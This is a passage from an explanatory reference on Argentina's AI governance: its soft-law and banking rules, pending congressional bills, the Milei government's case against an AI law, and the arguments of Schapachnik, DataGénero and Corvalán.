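Chile's government introduced its own bill in May 2024, also with risk categories, but in 2026 it moved away from them towards a more flexible text. In August 2026 the country still had no general AI law. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026) use Chile as a case study in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*. The change weakens the 2023 view that Argentina's neighbours were converging on the European structure, but it isn't evidence that the structure failed, because Chile never put it into effect.

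Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi (2026), in *El desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial*, compared EU and Latin American rules and found no common regional strategy. In a consultancy report, IT en Línea (2025) criticises what it calls "tecnopánico", a tendency to regulate through control and penalties before enabling innovation. It points to El Salvador, whose law promotes AI and gives the lead authority a promotional role. The warning is reasonable for a country with few AI companies and a weak regulator, but it is still a forecast because Latin America has had little time to see how a strict AI law works in practice.

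Corvalán has no traceable comment on the final Act, the proposed delay or Chile's change of course.

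## Argentina's existing rules, its bills and its deregulation policy

Argentina had no AI law, so the Argentine chapter of the 2023 comparison by Corvalán's team summarises two lower-ranking rules, one for the national public administration and one for banks. Congress has since received dozens of AI bills. President Javier Milei's government, in office since December 2023, opposes an AI law but has proposed a company law that would allow automated businesses.

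### Two rules below the rank of statute

On 1 June 2023, the national Undersecretariat of Information Technologies issued Disposition 2/2023, a set of recommendations for trustworthy AI. Corvalán and colleagues explain that it addresses only people in the public sector who lead innovation projects, develop technology, adopt tools made by others or write the specifications for buying them. It is based mainly on UNESCO's Recommendation, the OECD's principles and the principles from the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference. UBA-IALAB published a summary chart a week later, but this does not show that the laboratory thought recommendations were enough.

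The disposition is soft law. The Central Bank's Communication A 7724, by contrast, binds the financial institutions that the bank supervises. It deals with technology risk in general, and AI is one part of it. Senior managers must make sure that their institution assesses the impact of its AI, and at least one board member must sit on the committee that oversees technology. Besides documenting their purpose and telling customers, institutions that use AI, including software from outside suppliers, must:

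- assign responsibility for identifying the models and data, and set precise thresholds for reliability;
- analyse risks such as outdated training data, a mismatch between the model and real conditions, and harm to customers' privacy;
- take measures against bias towards groups of customers;
- document how far people can explain the model and interpret its results;
- review the results periodically.

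A bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants therefore has firmer duties than a ministry that uses it to assess applicants for a benefit. But the bank owes these duties mostly to its regulator, and the team's summary mentions no right for customers to demand an explanation or challenge a result. Neither rule covers the office where Prometea began, because it belongs to the City of Buenos Aires and is not a financial institution.

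### How many bills there are and why they return

In February 2024, Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación's *Dossier Legislativo Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) confirmed that no specific law governed the use of AI. That August, the lower house's science committee had 18 proposals to discuss. A year later, Guilera, Pomares and colleagues (2025) analysed 43 bills before Congress in *Marcos regulatorios de la IA*, a working paper from Universidad Torcuato Di Tella. They examined each bill's regulatory features, the conditions it would create for developing AI, and the effects of AI it addressed, and looked for subjects the bills left out.

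The number of bills is a poor measure of how close Argentina is to a law. Under Law 13.640, a bill lapses if neither chamber passes it in the parliamentary year it enters Congress or in the next one. A table Granero (2024) gave the lower house shows that a 2018 bill for a federal robotics council had lapsed in this way. Legislators can file the text again. In *Proyecto de Ley*, Romero (2025) asked the Senate in March 2025 to reintroduce a bill on controlling AI that the senator had first filed in August 2023.

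### A general law: bill 2130-D-2025

The Cámara de Diputados' *Ley Marco Normativo y de Desarrollo de los Sistemas de IA*, bill 2130-D-2025, would apply to those who supply, deploy, import, distribute or manufacture AI systems in Argentina. Five of its six aims follow the five aims of UNESCO's Recommendation in the same order and often in the same words. The differences are small but informative:

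| Subject | UNESCO's aims | The bill's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Framework of values, principles and actions | Universal, to guide states in making laws and policies | National, to guide state bodies |
| Private sector | Build ethics into every stage of a system's life | Adopt the law's own values, principles and actions |
| Equality | Includes gender equality | Adds "equity" but doesn't mention gender |
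| Environment | Preserve the environment, biodiversity and ecosystems | Minimise environmental impact |
| Sharing the benefits | Particular attention to low- and middle-income countries | No group of countries named |
| Promoting AI | Not a separate aim | Promote its development and adoption by the state and industry |

The bill would thus make voluntary guidance the stated purpose of a statute. Nobody could bring a claim in court based on those aims alone, and the bill's enforceable provisions draw on other sources. Its definition of AI is essentially the OECD's. Its three prohibited practices match those in Brazil's 2023 bill, as Corvalán's team summarised it, and its list of high-risk uses begins with the same items in the same order, from traffic and water networks to biometric identification. The team's 2023 summary is therefore a useful guide to this later bill, although there is no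 evidence that the drafters used it.

People affected by a system could ask for an explanation and would have to receive it within 15 calendar days, though the operator could extend that deadline once. They could also challenge results with legal effects and ask for human review, unless review is demonstrably impossible. A person would have to make the final decision if the result could be irreversible or could endanger someone's life. If someone alleged a violation, the operator would have to prove that it had complied with the law's principles.

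The bill's right to an explanation covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, which is the detail that matters most for a system like Prometea. A housing claimant could ask about the prediction behind a prosecutor's opinion without having to show that the opinion was a decision. This is this reference's own reading, and it assumes that a national law could bind the city's prosecution service. The bill also requires "complete traceability", which it defines as covering the data, the training and validation processes, and the decisions generated. Corvalán demanded in 2020 that each step be traceable to a result, but a developer could keep all the records the bill requires and still be unable to do this.

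### A law for the public sector only

The 2026 bill by deputies Cristian Andino and Roxana Monzón is narrower and easier to read. It would give people the right to know when AI had made, assisted or influenced an administrative decision. Public bodies would have to list every AI system in a national register, with its purpose, data type and risk assessment. Before introducing any system that could affect rights, they would have to assess its impact. They would also face periodic audits, regardless of that assessment, and the general results would be made public.

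The bill would prevent any AI system from fully replacing human involvement in decisions on matters such as social benefits, working conditions or access to public services. It would also ban social scoring, indiscriminate mass surveillance and fully automated decisions that restrict fundamental rights. Andino and Monzón argue that a lack of regulation isn't neutral, because it creates uncertainty and weakens people's safeguards.

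Several of these rules resemble the conditions Corvalán set for Prometea, especially human supervision and access to information about algorithms. The register and the published audits go further than anything in his 2018 presentation or his 2020 article. But the bill sets no penalties and doesn't specify how often audits are required or who conducts them. It also lets the executive choose the enforcing authority, so a government that opposed the law could put a weak body in charge of it.

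There is no traceable vote by either chamber on bill 2130-D-2025 or on Andino and Monzón's bill. Unless a chamber passes it, the 2025 bill will lapse in early 2027. On 25 November 2026, Sieira (2026) reported in *Diputados impulsan proyecto de "protección laboral" frente a la inteligencia artificial* on a new bill by Peronist deputies. The bill includes retraining, priority for redeploying workers and penalties for companies that don't comply. It deals with job protection, the condition for which Corvalán's own proposals contain no rule.

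There is no traceable record of Corvalán commenting publicly on any of these bills, either in committee or in the press. Neither his silence nor the bills' overlap with his conditions shows whether he supports them.

### The government's case against an AI law

The government's policy dates from 2024. Demian Reidel, then head of Milei's council of economic advisers, wanted Argentina to become the world's fourth AI centre and said investing there would give US companies "insurance" against growing regulatory risks at home and in Europe, according to El Cronista. The foreign ministry's *Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial* (January 2026) emphasises other advantages, including skilled workers and a strong education and science system.

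A 2024 El Cronista article on AI in the Argentine state quotes Federico Pinedo, the government's representative in G20 negotiations, calling for regulation "with the least possible intensity". Pinedo argued that the law should regulate people rather than AI, and should start from the public interest it is meant to protect. This could mean amending existing laws where AI creates a gap.

The same article reports that the state was already adopting AI. The Security Ministry had created a unit for it and assured legislators that the technology did not discriminate by nationality, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender. A person would check the results and discard false positives. But the ministry was still waiting for the tool, so it couldn't have tested it before giving this assurance. Checking for false positives also wouldn't reveal whether the software flagged members of some groups more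 often than others.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, gave the fullest argument against an AI law at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to El Cronista, he said most Argentine regulation came from interest groups that used the state to close off markets and win privileges. He wanted to remove such rules rather than redesign them, and described preventing any AI law as "my only task" at that moment. He argued that regulators are too good at imagining what might go wrong, and that politicians then overreact to a prominent incident and impose enormous costs. He thought it better to leave an activity free and respond if it causes a problem.

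This argument has some merit in Argentina. A law written in 2023 around the chatbots of that year could already be a poor fit for AI agents, and a small company can afford compliance less easily than a large one. But waiting for a problem means that it is discovered only after people have been harmed. Waiting also works only if someone can see the harm. A person denied benefits because of a biased model may never learn that a model was involved. A duty to disclose or keep records helps only if it exists before the harm occurs.

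Sturzenegger accepted, as the one exception, that the law would have to settle who is responsible when a robot acts on its own. That question soon arose over a government bill. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports that in June the minister went to the Senate to defend a bill replacing the 1972 company law. It would allow automated companies and decentralised autonomous organisations, which use software to carry out rules agreed by their members. The bill drew objections about liability, state control, money laundering and employment.

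Commentators disagree about how much the bill would change. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the companies regulator, said press coverage of "non-human corporations" went beyond what the bill contained. Vítolo noted that AI is not yet a legal subject in Argentina and proposed giving it legal personality to regulate it. Culshaw's *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (September 2026) described a bill backed by Milei as granting AI legal personality, and cited technology analysts who called it a leap into the void. The difference matters for anyone harmed by an automated company, because suing the software achieves little if it has no assets and the law shields the people behind it.

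The government also wants to use AI to review and change laws. La Capital de Mar del Plata's *IA y redacción de leyes* (November 2026) discussed Sturzenegger's plan to have AI agents audit, amend or repeal large bodies of legislation. Corvalán's 2018 condition of human supervision would be relevant to the plan, but he has no traceable comment on it.

### Two arguments for rules

Fernando Schapachnik, a computer scientist, argued before the lower house's science committee on 6 August 2024 that Argentina would have no AI exports without regulation (Schapachnik, 2024, *Primera reunión informativa sobre proyectos de Inteligencia Artificial*). The EU already checks whether other countries protect personal data well enough for it to flow there freely, and it confirmed in January 2024 that Argentina does. It also requires high-risk AI systems used on people in Europe to meet its standards, wherever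 the supplier is based. A country without its own rules could leave its software industry isolated.

The argument shows that Argentine exporters can't escape European rules by staying in a lightly regulated country, which limits the value of Reidel's "insurance", but it doesn't show that exports need an Argentine AI law. The EU approves countries for data transfers, but its AI Act requires the supplier to meet the standards. An Argentine company can do that without a law at home. A domestic law could still help by giving companies experience of similar duties and a local authority to consult.

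Schapachnik also had reasons unrelated to trade. His slides cite biased software in US criminal justice and in Amazon's recruitment, and a 2023 Labour Ministry estimate that 54% of formal private-sector jobs were in occupations where generative AI could do at least half the tasks. He also questions rules that apply only to AI, because rejecting job applicants for their skin colour is just as harmful when a simple programmed rule does it. A law on automated decisions would cover simple programs too, including the parts of a system like Prometea that only follow rules written by people.

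Schapachnik wanted a single technical agency to be responsible for enforcement, because Argentina couldn't afford separate bodies for cybersecurity and for promoting AI. His model was Uruguay's AGESIC, which handles all of the state's computing matters. The software industry's position was less absolute than the government's. At the same meeting, according to El Cronista, the industry chamber's president, Pablo Fiuza, warned that too much regulation could slow development but accepted that some uses in critical sectors needed close examination.

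DataGénero, an Argentine observatory that studies data from a gender perspective, supports regulation but finds many of the bills too vague. Glasserman Apicella (2024) reviewed nine of the bills for the organisation in *En Argentina ¿se busca regular la IA?*. One, by Jimena Latorre and Facundo Manes, would require developers to register AI systems and let an authority halt research that violated certain principles. Glasserman Apicella objected that the bill left the authority to write rules that Congress could write itself. Glasserman Apicella praised a general bill by Victoria Morales Gorleri for its right to an explanation and its new supervisory body, but noted that it only "encouraged" some safeguards and didn't specify who would run the body. DataGénero wanted civil society to have seats on it.

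Those objections apply equally to Andino and Monzón's later bill, which doesn't name an authority or say how often audits must take place. DataGénero also wants a model based on Argentina's own needs and less dependence on large technology companies, and warns against copying schemes imposed by the major technological powers. Bill 2130-D-2025 differs from this approach because it borrows its aims and risk categories.

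### Corvalán's talk in Neuquén

Corvalán's most direct public statement on how Argentina should respond to AI is his talk at the summit in Neuquén. The exact date is uncertain, but he gave it on a Monday before a second meeting planned for 25 April, most likely in 2025. According to Cutral Co al Instante, he argued that AI will change human beings whether they like it, fear it or expect it to replace them. He said society therefore has a historic opportunity to use it, and that rejecting it would be the worst course. He wanted AI to improve people as humans, he said, not leave them unemployed.

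His second point was that countries make progress when universities, companies and the state work "as a team". He thought Neuquén could become a centre for AI in energy if it combined its oil and gas industry with an ambitious technology policy. He also said that his team had worked with the United Nations, the Inter-American Development Bank, MIT and UNESCO, though he named no project with UNESCO.

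Corvalán and Sturzenegger both oppose resistance to AI, which the minister compared to candle makers protesting against the light bulb. Corvalán wants the state to invest, convene and take part, while Sturzenegger mainly wants it to stop regulating. A state can do both, however, and Corvalán's call for teamwork doesn't include a call for binding rules. Pinedo also believed that AI would spread in any case, and concluded from this that rules should be as light as possible. Corvalán drew no conclusion about the law in the reported parts of his talk.

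Corvalán is closer to Schapachnik on universities, which both consider essential to an AI industry. Schapachnik makes more specific proposals, including better pay for lecturers and more support for computing degrees at national universities, which train 82% of the country's computing workers. Corvalán's team of universities, companies and the state leaves out the civil society groups that DataGénero wants in the supervisory body. He may have omitted them only because of his audience in Neuquén, since his earlier conditions for Prometea covered discrimination and vulnerable people.
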